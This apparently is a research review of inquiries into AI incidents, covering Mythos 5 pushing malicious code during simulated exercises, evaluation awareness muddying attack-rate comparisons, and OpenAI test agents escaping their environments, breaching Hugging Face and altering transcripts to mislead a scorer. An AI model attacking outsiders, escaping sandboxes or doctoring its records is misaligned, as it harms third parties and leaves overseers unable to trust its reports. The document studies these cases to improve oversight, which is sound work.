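The change over time is better evidence. As the attack proceeded, Mythos 5 wrote more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the results of Mythos 5's actions in 25 runs, without Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Anthropic had found a similar drift in a different incident, using a different method.

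AISI's researchers had the models' complete reasoning but report no readings of activations. They acknowledge that their two main sources, reasoning and answers, both come from the models under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. They suspect that the model's bias serves the completion of its task, but say this is difficult to analyse. They reached nearly the same diagnosis as Anthropic without internal evidence, which suggests that it was not essential for recognising the bias, though it might have helped to determine the motive.

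### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Both organisations found that newer Claude models attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated explains the decline.

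A test could overstate the danger if a model attacks more readily because it thinks the internet is simulated, or understate it if the model holds back because it thinks its good behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

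Anthropic had given evidence for the training explanation in September. When it trained Mythos 5, it left out some early environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. To test the effect, it continued training a midway version of the model with a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model's reasoning averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway version.

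This experiment is good evidence that the extra training lowered the scores, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the training might have lowered them by making the model better at recognising tests. AISI's figures don't settle it either, because they count only awareness that a model writes down or reveals when asked.

Internal evidence could be more useful here than it was for the incidents themselves. Researchers could give both versions of Mythos 5 the same prompts and compare NLA descriptions or probe scores for signs of unspoken evaluation awareness. If the signs were equally common in both versions, greater awareness would be a less likely explanation for the improvement. If they were more common in the version with extra training, researchers could steer against them, using unrelated directions as controls, to test whether they affect the attack rate. Only Anthropic, or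 someone it gives access to, could do this.

### Investigators without access to the model

The inquiry into another July incident shows how little evidence investigators may have. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, examined the case with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes their evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a message board the agents had used.

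METR could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not access the model either. This ruled out the follow-up questions and resampling that Anthropic and AISI relied on, and any new reading of activations. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words.

The transcripts were also less reliable than in the other inquiries. The agents had researched how to alter them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones.

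METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents as well. For an initial eight weeks, it has what Anthropic describes as wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

Henry argues that cases like the one at OpenAI need evidence that does not depend on what the agents wrote. He cites Neel Nanda's view that even an unreliable internal signal is useful if its errors differ from those of other safeguards. Henry also accepts that current tools are immature and that his own probes detect concepts rather than intent.

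Reading the activations afterwards would not have fully solved the problem of altered transcripts, because re-running the model on a transcript that an agent has changed yields only the activations for the altered version. A developer would need to record selected readings, such as probe scores, while the agent works and store them where it cannot rewrite them. The developer would also have to keep the model available so that investigators can test what those readings mean.
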